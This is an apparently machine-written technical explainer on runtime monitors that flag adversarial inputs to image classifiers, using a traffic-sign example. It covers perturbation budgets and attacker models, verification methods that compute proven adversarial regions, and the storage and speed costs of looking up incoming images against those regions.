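# Runtime monitoring of deployed image classifiers for known adversarial regions

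## What a runtime monitor for an image classifier does

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30". A runtime monitor is a second component that inspects every picture while the system is in service and determines whether the rest of the system should use the label. If the monitor flags a picture, the system drops the label and does something safer. For example, a car might slow down, or a website might send the picture to a human reviewer.

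Image classifiers need monitors because an attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the manual for an open-source library of attacks and defences, divides the defences into model hardening, such as training the classifier on attacked pictures, and runtime detection. A monitor does runtime detection, which leaves the classifier unchanged and so suits an operator who cannot retrain it.

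### The classifier and the traffic-sign example

The running example is a traffic-sign classifier that takes colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so to a computer a picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits, so nobody can check them one at a time.

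The classifier is a function *f* that turns the 3,072 values of a picture *x* into one score per class. The label is the class with the highest score:

$$y(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If "stop" scores 9.1 and "speed limit 30" scores 8.9, the label is "stop" and the margin is 0.2.

The example resembles real systems. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe a public set of 51,840 pictures of German road signs in 43 classes, which they cut from about ten hours of video. The pictures range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the data, so a classifier with a fixed input size needs software to resize them first. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a small neural network of this kind, which takes 32 by 32 colour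 pictures and outputs 43 scores.

The example assumes a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, though the camera that recorded the German data ran at 25. At 30 frames a second, the system has about 33 milliseconds to do all its work on each frame, including monitoring.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and regions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the attempt an evasion attack. The attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one).

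The perturbation budget quantifies "slightly" as the largest change the attacker is assumed to make. If *x* is the original picture and δ is the change, the altered picture is *x* + δ. Most papers measure δ with one of two norms. The maximum-change norm is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Maximum-change and Euclidean budgets of the same size allow different attacks. If an attacker changes a grey picture of two pixels from (100, 200) to (103, 196), the maximum change is 4 and the Euclidean length of the change is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A maximum-change budget of 4 allows this change, because it allows any picture in the square where the first value is between 96 and 104 and the second is between 196 and 204. A Euclidean budget of 4 allows only pictures in the disc that fits inside that square, and (103, 196) lies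 outside the disc.

With 3,072 values the two measures differ much more. Changing every value by 4 levels is hard to see, yet the change has a Euclidean length of about 222. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 222 could instead change a single value most of the way from black to full brightness. A budget therefore means little without its norm. It also needs a scale, because many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, test a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on that scale with photographs that are also 32 by 32 pixels. Spread evenly, that budget changes each value by about 2.3 levels.

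Images close to an adversarial example tend to fool the classifier too. Suppose a classifier mislabels every two-pixel picture whose first value is between 102 and 104 and second is between 196 and 198. Those pictures form a rectangular adversarial region, a connected set of inputs on which the classifier is wrong. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) compute such regions and prove that the classifier is wrong everywhere in them. Other regions are only estimates from samples.

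The proof establishes that the classifier labels every picture in the region "speed limit 30", but a program cannot prove that all those pictures really show a stop sign. Everyone instead assumes that the changes are too small to turn one sign into another. Dimitrov and colleagues developed the regions to produce stronger attacks, and the idea of using them to recognise attacks on a system in service is an inference from their work.

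### One picture's path through the system

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera delivers a frame about every 33 milliseconds. Other software finds the sign in each frame, crops it and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, then sends the resulting 3,072 values to the monitor and the classifier. The classifier's label, "stop", goes to the software that plans the car's movements unless the monitor raises a flag, in which case the label is withheld and the fallback takes over.

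An image that a user uploads to a website goes through the same steps, but the time limit is longer. Zhang and colleagues give the limit as tens of milliseconds for driving and hundreds of milliseconds for content moderation or identity checks.

The monitor can run after the classifier, as long as any alarm comes before anything acts on the label. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), the classifier first labels each image. The monitor then inspects the image itself, the activations (the outputs of neurons inside the network) or the final scores, and an alarm cancels the label.

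A monitor can use lookup to decide which images to flag. Engineers compute adversarial regions and store them before deployment, and the monitor flags any image that falls inside one. This method can only catch attacks that fall inside the stored regions.

Another option is a detector, a formula or trained model that scores each picture. The monitor flags any picture whose score reaches a threshold. A detector can catch attacks that nobody has computed in advance, but it will also flag some pictures that are not attacks.

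The monitor can also measure how close each picture is to a change of label when it arrives. Zhang and colleagues build on the fact that a small change to a picture can shift the classifier's scores by only a limited amount. An attacker limited to small changes may push a picture across the boundary between two labels but cannot push it far past, so a successful attack leaves the picture close to the boundary. Many clean pictures are also close to the boundary. A designer can combine all these methods, for example by trying the lookup first and scoring the pictures it lets through.

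### Error rates and guarantees

Two rates describe how well a monitor works on a test set. The true positive rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it flags; an altered picture that still gets the right label does not count. The false positive rate is the share of clean pictures that it flags. If a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 successful attacks and 100 of 10,000 clean pictures, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. At 30 frames a second, with a sign in every frame, a 1% false positive rate means about 18 false alarms a minute.

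Neither rate is worth much alone. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate and is useless.

Coverage, the share of possible attacks that the monitor would catch, is harder to measure. The 90% above applies only to the 1,000 attacks that a tester generated, and a real attacker can use others. Test results are most misleading for lookup. If the tester draws the attacks from the stored regions, the monitor catches all of them, even though its coverage may be close to zero.

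Ferreira and colleagues score every alarm twice, once for whether the monitor was right about the input and once for whether cancelling the label helped. If a monitor flags an unaltered picture that the classifier mislabelled, the alarm counts as false on the first score but useful on the second.

Some monitors come with a mathematical guarantee, and the guarantee can point in either of two opposite directions:

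- **Everything flagged is adversarial.** The monitor never flags a clean picture, but it may miss attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute a guarantee of this form to an earlier detector by Shumailov and colleagues. Lookup in proven regions would give something close to it, since any picture that lands in such a region gets a wrong label, whoever or whatever put it there.
- **Every attack within the budget is flagged.** The monitor misses no successful attack up to the stated size, but it may flag clean pictures too. Zhang and colleagues aim for this one, and they make no claim about attackers who exceed the budget.

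A monitor can trivially satisfy a guarantee against false alarms by never flagging an input, or one against missed attacks by always flagging, so either guarantee is informative only alongside the rate of the other error. For a car that can easily slow down, missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, so the guarantee against missed attacks is the natural choice. A service whose human reviewers are already overloaded might prefer the guarantee against false alarms.

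Research on patch attacks, in which the attacker can repaint one small area of a picture in any way, applies the second guarantee to individual clean pictures. The designer certifies a clean picture if every harmful patched version of it would raise a warning. The definition of "harmful" varies between papers. *CrossCert* (2024) covers patched versions whose label differs from the one the classifier gave the clean picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers every patched version whose label is wrong.

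The two definitions differ when the classifier is already wrong before the attack. Zhou and colleagues imagine a cliff warning sign that the classifier misreads as a no-limit sign, while the monitor correctly raises a flag. An attacker could add a patch that leaves the wrong label in place but suppresses the flag, so the car would drive on. The narrower guarantee does not cover this attack because the label has not changed.

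### Which attacker to plan for

A designer also has to make assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. The most pessimistic assumption is full knowledge, which NIST and most of the literature call the white-box setting. The attacker has the network and its parameters, and can calculate which change to each pixel raises the score of the wrong class fastest. NIST's definition extends to adaptive attackers, who also know about the monitor and design inputs to get past both it and the classifier. NIST recounts that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, so this is the right assumption for testing a defence, although it is a strong one to make about any real criminal.

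In the black-box setting, an attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's output, as any user of an upload form can. Some services return scores and others return only a label, and NIST describes working attacks for both. Recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also skip the queries, train a substitute classifier and attack that, hoping the same attack works on the real one.

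Physical attackers print a patch or put stickers on a sign instead of editing pixel values directly, and the alteration has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. A limit on how much each pixel can change describes such attacks poorly. The formal model in Zhou and colleagues fits better, because the attacker can place the patch anywhere and set the pixels inside it to any value, but can't change anything outside it.

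*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models, using printed patches meant to make a car miss a stop sign or a 25 mph limit. The patches had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and vehicle, though the attack worked every time against certain functions of certain vehicles. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

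Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is part of the explanation. Once these cars recognise a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so a patch that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If a monitor judges frames one by one, a single missed frame could therefore be enough to put a false sign in the car's memory. The monitor in the traffic-sign example would also miss a patch that hides a sign altogether, because the software that crops signs from the image would have nothing to pass on.

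Real attackers may not use this mathematics. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Cropping can change nearly every pixel by a large amount, far beyond the usual limits on perturbation size.

### Adversarial is not the same as unfamiliar

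A monitor can be right to flag an image that no attacker has altered, such as one of a sign half covered by snow or a sign from a country missing from the training data. Such inputs are usually called out-of-distribution, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains in its general sense as dissimilar to the training set. The standard test for them compares a score with a threshold, as an adversarial detector does, so the two are easy to confuse.

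Ferreira and colleagues use the broad term for five things: new classes, gradual shifts in the data, noise, severe sensor failures and adversarial inputs. They still build a separate test set for each, which makes sense because the effects differ. A snow-covered stop sign looks strange but may still get the right label, while an adversarial change of two levels per pixel leaves the sign looking ordinary but causes the classifier to mislabel it.

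Detectors of unfamiliar inputs react to attacks, but not reliably. According to *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), earlier detectors tend to flag adversarial versions of familiar images as unfamiliar, and attacks on either familiar or unfamiliar images sharply reduce their accuracy. Testing such a detector on foreign road signs therefore reveals very little about how it will handle an altered German sign.

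## Computing adversarial regions before deployment

Attack software routinely finds single adversarial examples, but lookup requires regions where every image is adversarial. Expanding one example into such a region is harder because the region can contain far more images than anyone could test. It requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region at once.

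### How a verifier bounds a network over a box

The region is usually a box, which sets a minimum and maximum for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The verifier works out what each neuron could output for any image in the box, layer by layer, until it reaches the class scores.

Each neuron starts with a weighted sum of its inputs. The largest possible sum over a box is easy to find: set each input to its upper limit where its weight is positive and to its lower limit where its weight is negative. The trouble comes afterwards. The networks in this section apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If the sum is negative everywhere in the box, the output is always zero, and if it is positive everywhere, the output equals the sum. If it could be either, the neuron is "unstable", and the verifier traps the bent ReLU curve between two straight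 lines. For a sum *z* that lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If *z* runs from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75*z* + 0.75. At *z* = 0 the true output is 0, but the verifier has to allow for anything up to 0.75. This slack builds up with every unstable neuron.

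In exchange, the verifier can chain the straight lines together into simple formulas that run from the pixels to the scores. To prove that a whole box gets the wrong label *t*, it computes a linear function for every other class *k* that satisfies

$$L_k(x) \;\le\; f_t(x) - f_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box takes one pass through the pixels. If the minimum is above zero for every *k*, the classifier gives label *t* to every picture in the box. If any minimum is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the box may contain a picture with another label, or the slack may have pushed the minimum below zero even though every picture gets label *t*.

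Exact methods avoid the slack, but they can be too slow to be practical. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Engineers normally use these bounds to prove that a box around a clean image contains no adversarial examples. Dimitrov and colleagues use the same calculation to prove that every image in a box is adversarial.

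### PARADE on a picture of two pixels

Their method, PARADE, is easiest to follow on a toy classifier for two-pixel images, where each pixel is between 0 and 1. Suppose it labels an image "speed limit 30" when *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 1 and "stop" otherwise. The source image is a stop sign at (0.4, 0.4), and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2, so they can produce any image in the square from 0.2 to 0.6 on both axes. The adversarial part of that square is the triangle with corners (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), which has an area of 0.02, one eighth of the square's area.

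PARADE first runs ordinary attacks and draws the smallest box around the successful ones. For pixel changes, Dimitrov and colleagues used 5,000 adversarial examples, half from each of two attack algorithms. In the toy case, the attacks scatter over the triangle, so the box is close to [0.4, 0.6] on both axes, and half of it is not adversarial.

Next, the verifier tries to prove that the box is adversarial throughout. The toy classifier is linear, so *L*(*x*) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 with no slack. Its minimum over the box is −0.2, at the corner (0.4, 0.4), so the proof fails.

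PARADE then shrinks the box. Taking the *L* with the lowest minimum, it looks for new lower limits *l* and upper limits *u*, inside the old ones, that solve

$$\max_{l,\,u} \sum_j (u_j - l_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{x \in [l,u]} L(x) \ge -p$$

The sum is the total width of the box over all pixels, and *p* is the shortfall that PARADE allows in this round. The total width and the minimum of *L* are both linear in the limits, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly even with thousands of variables. The verifier then computes a new *L* for the smaller box, and the cycle repeats until the minimum is no longer negative.

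Setting *p* to zero immediately would finish in one round but throw away too much, because the old *L* comes from the larger box, where the slack was worse, and is too pessimistic for the smaller one. PARADE instead sets *p* to a fraction *c* of the current shortfall. With *c* = 0.5, the toy shortfall goes from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05 and so on, until *p* falls below a small threshold and PARADE sets it to zero. In one test on scaled and shifted digits, raising *c* from 0.45 to 0.85 increased the number of proven regions from 25 to 44, out of 46 attempted, but also increased the average time from 264 to 871 seconds.

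The best box in the toy case is [0.5, 0.6] on both axes. It has an area of 0.01, which covers half the triangle, and its lower-left corner sits exactly on the dividing line. No allowed box is larger, because the lower-left corner must satisfy *l*₁ + *l*₂ ≥ 1, and under that condition the area (0.6 − *l*₁)(0.6 − *l*₂) is largest at *l*₁ = *l*₂ = 0.5.

The linear program won't necessarily find this box, because it maximises total width, and every box with its lower-left corner on the dividing line has the same total width, 0.2. The line segment from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.6) scores as well as the square but has no area. Something similar happens at full scale, where Dimitrov and colleagues report that a few pixels in each region can take only one value while most have a wide range. An incoming picture would have to match those pixels exactly to fall in the region.

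An optional last step replaces the box with a polyhedron, which takes longer to compute but has slanted faces. In the toy case, the polyhedron could recover the entire triangle.

### What PARADE found

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on the first 100 test images of two standard datasets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes). They tried to compute one region for each pair of an image and a wrong label on which the attacks had succeeded. A region counted as a success only if it contained more than 1,000 adversarial examples. The baseline shrinks every side of the box by the same amount.

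| Network (neurons) | Regions attempted | Proven by baseline | Proven by PARADE | Median size, baseline | Median size, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected (1,610) | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10²⁴ | 10¹²¹ |
| Digits, small convolutional (3,604) | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10³³⁹ | 10⁴⁹⁴ |
| Digits, large convolutional (48,064) | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10⁹ | 10¹³⁷ |
| Photographs, small convolutional (4,852) | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10³⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁸⁶ |
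| Photographs, large convolutional (62,464) | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10³⁸⁰ | 10⁵⁷³ |

In total, PARADE proved 193 of 194 regions and the baseline proved 141. PARADE's one failure came from a starting box that was already too small to count. In a separate test on a fully connected digit classifier, PARADE proved all 84 regions and a method by Liu and colleagues proved 76. The median region held 10¹⁸⁴ pictures for PARADE and 10⁴⁶ for the other method.

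A region of 10⁵⁷³ pictures can still miss most of the pictures within the perturbation budget, because a high-dimensional box has an enormous volume even when it is very thin. The budget on that network was 0.008 on a scale of 0 to 1, or two brightness levels in each direction. Each of the 3,072 values can therefore take up to five levels, which gives about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures within the budget. If the count is in whole levels, a region of 10⁵⁷³ pictures allows an average of only about one and a half levels per value.

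Each region for the photographs took about two minutes to compute on a 16-core machine. At that rate, the same machine would need 72 days to compute one region for every picture in the German road-sign set, but a manufacturer could easily shorten that by using more machines. The size of the network is a harder limit. Dimitrov and colleagues describe their 62,464-neuron network as among the largest that verifiers could handle precisely, and say that ImageNet, a standard set of much larger photographs, was out of reach. These limits allow for a traffic-sign classifier, which takes small images, but rule out a general-purpose vision model.

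PARADE also handles rotation, scaling, shearing, shifts and changes of brightness. For these, it shrinks a box of three or four parameters, such as the angle of rotation, instead of a box of pixel values. It maximises the logarithm of the box's volume, which would select the square in the toy case. Across nine combinations of transformations and networks, it proved 356 of 392 regions, compared with 33 for a baseline given about as much time. The average time per region ranged from 6 to 25 minutes. These regions matter for a road sign because a camera sees it at many angles and distances.

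Sampling pictures from a candidate region and checking that they fool the classifier is easier than proving that the whole region is adversarial, but it can miss parts of the region where most pictures are not adversarial. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted a sampling method by Athalye and colleagues and accepted any region where at least 90% of the samples were adversarial. This produced 24 regions, in which an average of 95.5% of samples were adversarial. They then sampled from a smaller box at the corner of each region nearest to the original picture, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half the samples were adversarial, and in nine corners none were.

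With three parameters, such a corner makes up only a thousandth of the region's volume, so random samples rarely fall in it. Errors there are among the worst for a monitor because the images are the closest to the clean original. A monitor that relied on the sampled region would flag these images even though the classifier gets them right.

Because Dimitrov and colleagues meant the regions as attacks, they tested the middle point of each one against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. On average, the smoothed classifier kept the wrong label over a radius two to six times as large as for the individual attacks or the baseline's regions. The experiments show that the regions exist and that a computer can find them in minutes. Dimitrov and colleagues did not test whether a later attack, on a different picture of the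 same sign, would fall inside one.

### Cutting the input space into pieces

PARADE only explores around the attacks it starts with. VERAPAK, a verification program from Utah State University, starts with all the inputs the attacker can reach and repeatedly divides them into boxes. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes its main loop. VERAPAK takes a box from a queue and passes it to a verifier, which classes it as safe, unsafe or unknown. If the box is unknown, VERAPAK splits it into smaller ones, runs quick attacks on them and returns them to the queue. When it already has an adversarial example inside a box, it splits the box to isolate that example in one piece.

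The toy classifier shows why this can recover more than a single box. Halving the attacker's square along both axes gives four boxes. Three are safe because they contain no picture whose values add up to more than 1. The fourth, [0.4, 0.6] on both axes, is mixed. Cutting it into four gives one safe box, one adversarial box (the same [0.5, 0.6] square as before) and two mixed boxes along the dividing line. The adversarial box covers half the triangle. Another round brings the coverage to three quarters, and each round after that covers half of what is left while doubling the number of mixed boxes. After ten rounds that produce adversarial boxes, 1,023 of them cover 99.9% of the triangle.

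Halving every side of a box once produces only four boxes when the input has two pixels, but 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, when it has 3,072 values. VERAPAK therefore cuts only some of the dimensions at a time, typically starting with the widest.

Davis and colleagues proved that the cutting always ends, because the computer's number format eventually has no value left between the two sides of a box. However, their bound is too large to be much use in practice. For 3,072 values that each start with a width of 1, it allows up to 457,728 successive halvings along one branch.

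VERAPAK calls a box unsafe if it contains at least one adversarial example. That is enough reason to distrust the network in that box, but not to flag every picture in it, since most of them could be fine. The specification in Davis and colleagues also allows an attached verifier to report that every picture in a box is adversarial, and only boxes with that result could be added to the stored regions.

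The published results mostly concern the weaker kind. Smith (2020), in *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a similar loop before joining the VERAPAK team. In five minutes on a German road-sign network, with widest-first cutting, the program found 113,822 adversarial examples and listed 14,756 unsafe boxes. The allowed change was very large, at 0.4 in each direction on a scale of 0 to 1, or 102 brightness levels. Changes that large can alter what a person sees, so many of these adversarial examples may not be real classification errors.

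How large a network VERAPAK can handle depends on the verifier attached to it, and Davis and colleagues give no figures.

### Working backwards from the label

A third approach starts from the classifier's output. The preimage of a label is the set of all inputs that the classifier gives that label. The adversarial part of a budget is therefore the preimage of the wrong labels within that budget. A program that could describe this set would supply the stored regions directly.

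PREMAP, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, approximates preimages with the same linear bounds that PARADE uses. When the minimum of *L* over a box is negative, PARADE shrinks the box, while PREMAP keeps the part where every *L* is at least zero. Since *L* never exceeds the true gap between the scores, every picture in that part must have the chosen label. The part is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces that need not line up with the axes. In the toy case the bounds are exact, so PREMAP would get the whole triangle at the first attempt.

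For a real network, the first polytope may be tiny or even empty. PREMAP then divides the box and tries again on each piece. When there are many pixels, it instead divides the pictures by whether an unstable neuron's sum is negative. The neuron is then stable in both pieces, so its slack disappears. The user can stop at any time and have a valid set of polytopes that don't overlap.

The computation needed rises steeply with the budget. On a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed two polytopes and about three seconds to cover the whole target set at a budget of 0.06. At 0.09, they needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75% of it. For patches, a 3 by 3 pixel patch in the centre of the picture took under three seconds, but a 4 by 4 patch took 678 polytopes and nearly nine minutes to cover only 43%.

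All these tests approximated the set of pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Mathematically, a user could instead approximate the set that receives a particular wrong label, and a 43-class road-sign network would need 42 such runs for each source picture. But adversarial pictures may be a tiny share of the pictures within the budget, so the random samples that PREMAP uses to decide which piece to divide next could miss them. The published tests did not face this problem. If one picture in a million is adversarial, 2,000 samples have about a 0.2% chance of including any.

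*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Its program, PREMAP2, computes tighter bounds, makes better choices about which neurons to split on, and draws new samples when a piece has too few. The researchers tested it on 32 by 32 pixel images, including the German road signs, with patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels and a limit of ten minutes per run on one graphics card. On the harder patch problems, it finished within the limit about three times as often as the original. The convolutional network had only four layers, and even the largest patch let only 108 of the 3,072 input values vary.

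PREMAP2 also saves time by discarding pieces in which no sample has the target label. This is sensible for common labels, but a search for rare adversarial images could discard the pieces that contain them.

### Counting and sampling

Knowing what share of the adversarial pictures the stored regions contain would be useful. Computing this share exactly requires counting all the adversarial pictures within the budget, which is at least as hard as exact verification, because the count also determines whether any exist.

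Checking every picture in a box is practical only for very small boxes. Smith's program does this for boxes of up to roughly 10,000 pictures. If each value can move one level up or down, a box exceeds that limit once nine of a picture's 3,072 values can vary. Smith puts the practical limit at about a million pictures, which allows twelve values to vary.

The other exact method fixes every ReLU as on or off, which makes the network linear and its preimage easy to write down, but the number of on-off patterns can double with each extra neuron. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran an exact program on a parking network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons. It took about 53 minutes, while PREMAP covered about 95% of the same set in roughly one second.

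Sampling takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 random pictures from a region and every one is adversarial. If the true adversarial share were *s*, this would happen with probability *s*¹⁰⁰⁰, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that *s* is at least 99.7%. In a region of 10⁵⁷³ pictures, the remaining 0.3% could still be 3 × 10⁵⁷⁰ pictures that the classifier gets right. Sampling also doesn't show where those pictures are, which is how the corners in the PARADE experiment could fail so badly. The guarantee holds only for one region chosen in advance. An engineer who tests thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that pass will keep some that passed only by chance.

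PREMAP2 combines proof and sampling more usefully. It proves that every picture in each polytope has the chosen label, and uses sampling only to estimate how much of the full set the polytopes cover. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals to these estimates, and with 2,000 samples the intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks. An error in an estimate would mislead an engineer about coverage, but it would not put a correctly labelled picture into a stored region.

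### Why a proof can fail on the deployed machine

A proof concerns a mathematical function, but the classifier in a car is a program that rounds its numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A graphics chip may add up a neuron's inputs in a different order from the verifier's computer and get a slightly different score. Engineers often round further by storing the network's weights in 8 bits to save time, which makes the network a different function.

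Small differences matter only where the scores are nearly tied, but PARADE tends to produce regions that include such points, because it accepts a box as soon as the minimum of *L* reaches zero and keeps the box as large as it can. In the toy case, the corner (0.5, 0.5) is an exact tie, and rounding could settle it either way. The obvious remedy is to require a minimum somewhat above zero, by a margin that depends on the chip. Requiring 0.01 would shrink the toy box to [0.505, 0.6] on both axes and remove about a tenth of its area.

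Some verifiers don't account for rounding even in their own calculations. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the version of VERAPAK entered that year as "not floating point sound". The newer proof by Davis and colleagues shows that VERAPAK's cutting leaves no gaps or overlaps, but it assumes exact real numbers because reasoning about rounded ones is too demanding for the proof software. They also tested the actual code on 100,000 random boxes and found no violations beyond a small tolerance for rounding. Their guarantee also depends on the attached verifier being correct.

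That is hard to establish, because verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that benchmarks usually lack known answers for the hard cases. If a new verifier reports a proof that no other program can produce, there may be nothing to check it against. The paper proposes a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, which would expose false proofs. A second program can also check each proof afterward, and Davis and colleagues cite such a checker for a verifier called Marabou.

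Another, simpler test of stored adversarial regions is to run the deployed classifier, on the deployed chip, at the corner of each region where *L* is lowest. A correct label there disqualifies the region, but an incorrect label proves little about the rest of it. Engineers also need to recompute all the stored regions whenever the network's weights change.

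## Checking an image against the stored regions

Once engineers have computed the regions, the monitor checks whether each incoming image lies inside any of them. No published monitor seems to look up pixel values in stored adversarial regions, so the computing requirements below are mostly calculated, with some timings from a similar system.

### Testing a box, a polyhedron and a ball

A picture *x* is inside a box with lower limits *l* and upper limits *u* if

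$$l_j \le x_j \le u_j \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, 3072$$

A picture is outside a box if any of its pixel values is outside the box's limits for that pixel. In the two-pixel example, the best box was [0.5, 0.6] on both axes. It contains the picture (0.55, 0.58) but not (0.45, 0.58), because 0.45 is below 0.5. The monitor would therefore miss the second picture, even though the classifier mislabels it.

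Each face of a polyhedron is a linear inequality. To check one, the monitor multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a limit. The toy triangle needs only three inequalities (*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1, *x*₁ ≤ 0.6 and *x*₂ ≤ 0.6), and the point (0.45, 0.58) satisfies all of them, so it is inside. For a full-size image, a slanted face needs 3,072 weights, which take up about 12 kilobytes at four bytes each, twice as much as an entire box. The polyhedra that Dimitrov and colleagues compute can have many faces, because each round adds as many as two faces for every unstable neuron. A polyhedron with 1,000 slanted faces would take up about 12 megabytes and require about three million multiplications per image.

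A ball has a centre *c* and a radius *r*, and an image is inside it if the image's distance from *c* is at most *r*. Storing a ball takes about half the space of storing a box. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give an example from a five-input aircraft collision-avoidance network in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. The ball has centre (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) and radius 0.28, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute differences. The input (0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30) is inside because its distance from the centre is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.19.

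### Regions of rotations and scalings

None of these tests works directly on a region of rotations or scalings. Such a region is a range of settings applied to one source picture, for example an angle between 5 and 8 degrees and an enlargement between 2% and 6%. The camera delivers only pixels, so for every stored region the monitor would have to search for settings that turn the source picture into the incoming one. Usually no settings would do so exactly, because a new photograph also has different noise and lighting.

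To prove a range of settings adversarial, the verifier builds a polyhedron of pixel values that contains every resulting picture, then proves that the classifier gives the wrong label throughout it. Dimitrov and colleagues also compute a box inside each polyhedron, to get a lower limit on the number of pictures in the polyhedron. For one combination of rotation, scaling and shearing, the median lower limit was 10⁵⁹⁹. A monitor could store these boxes and use the ordinary test, but it would miss any picture that lies in a polyhedron but outside its box.

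### Storage and speed

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each limit fits in one byte. Rounding lower limits up and upper limits down ensures that rounding never adds an unproven picture to the box. A box for the traffic-sign classifier takes 6,144 bytes, and a full test takes 6,144 comparisons. For 10,000 boxes, that comes to 61 megabytes and 61 million comparisons. A computer whose memory delivers 20 gigabytes a second could read all the boxes in about 3 milliseconds, well within the 33 available per frame. Computing the boxes one after another, at two minutes each, would take about two weeks.

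A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each box would take up about 300 kilobytes and 10,000 boxes would take up 3 gigabytes. Reading them all would take the same computer 150 milliseconds, which is too long for driving but possibly acceptable for uploads.

The monitor rarely needs to check all of an image's values against a box, because it can rule the box out at the first value outside its limits. If an ordinary image has a 50% chance of satisfying each pair of limits, the monitor checks two values per box on average. At two comparisons per value, 10,000 boxes take about 40,000 comparisons. The monitor should start with the narrowest limits, such as those of the few pixels that PARADE restricts to a single value.

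The classifier's label narrows the search further. Every picture in a proven region gets the same wrong label, so if the classifier returns "speed limit 30", the monitor can skip every region proven for a different label. If the 10,000 boxes are spread evenly over 43 labels, only about 233 remain to be checked.

Databases often speed up searches with a tree that repeatedly divides the space, so the program can skip whole branches, but this works poorly for images. In a k-d tree, a common design for storing points, the search effort grows roughly as *n* to the power 1 − 1/*d*, where *n* is the number of points and *d* is the number of values in each. For 10,000 points this gives 100 when *d* is 2, but about 9,970 when *d* is 3,072, so the tree saves almost no work. R-trees, which can store boxes, also divide the space and have the same problem.

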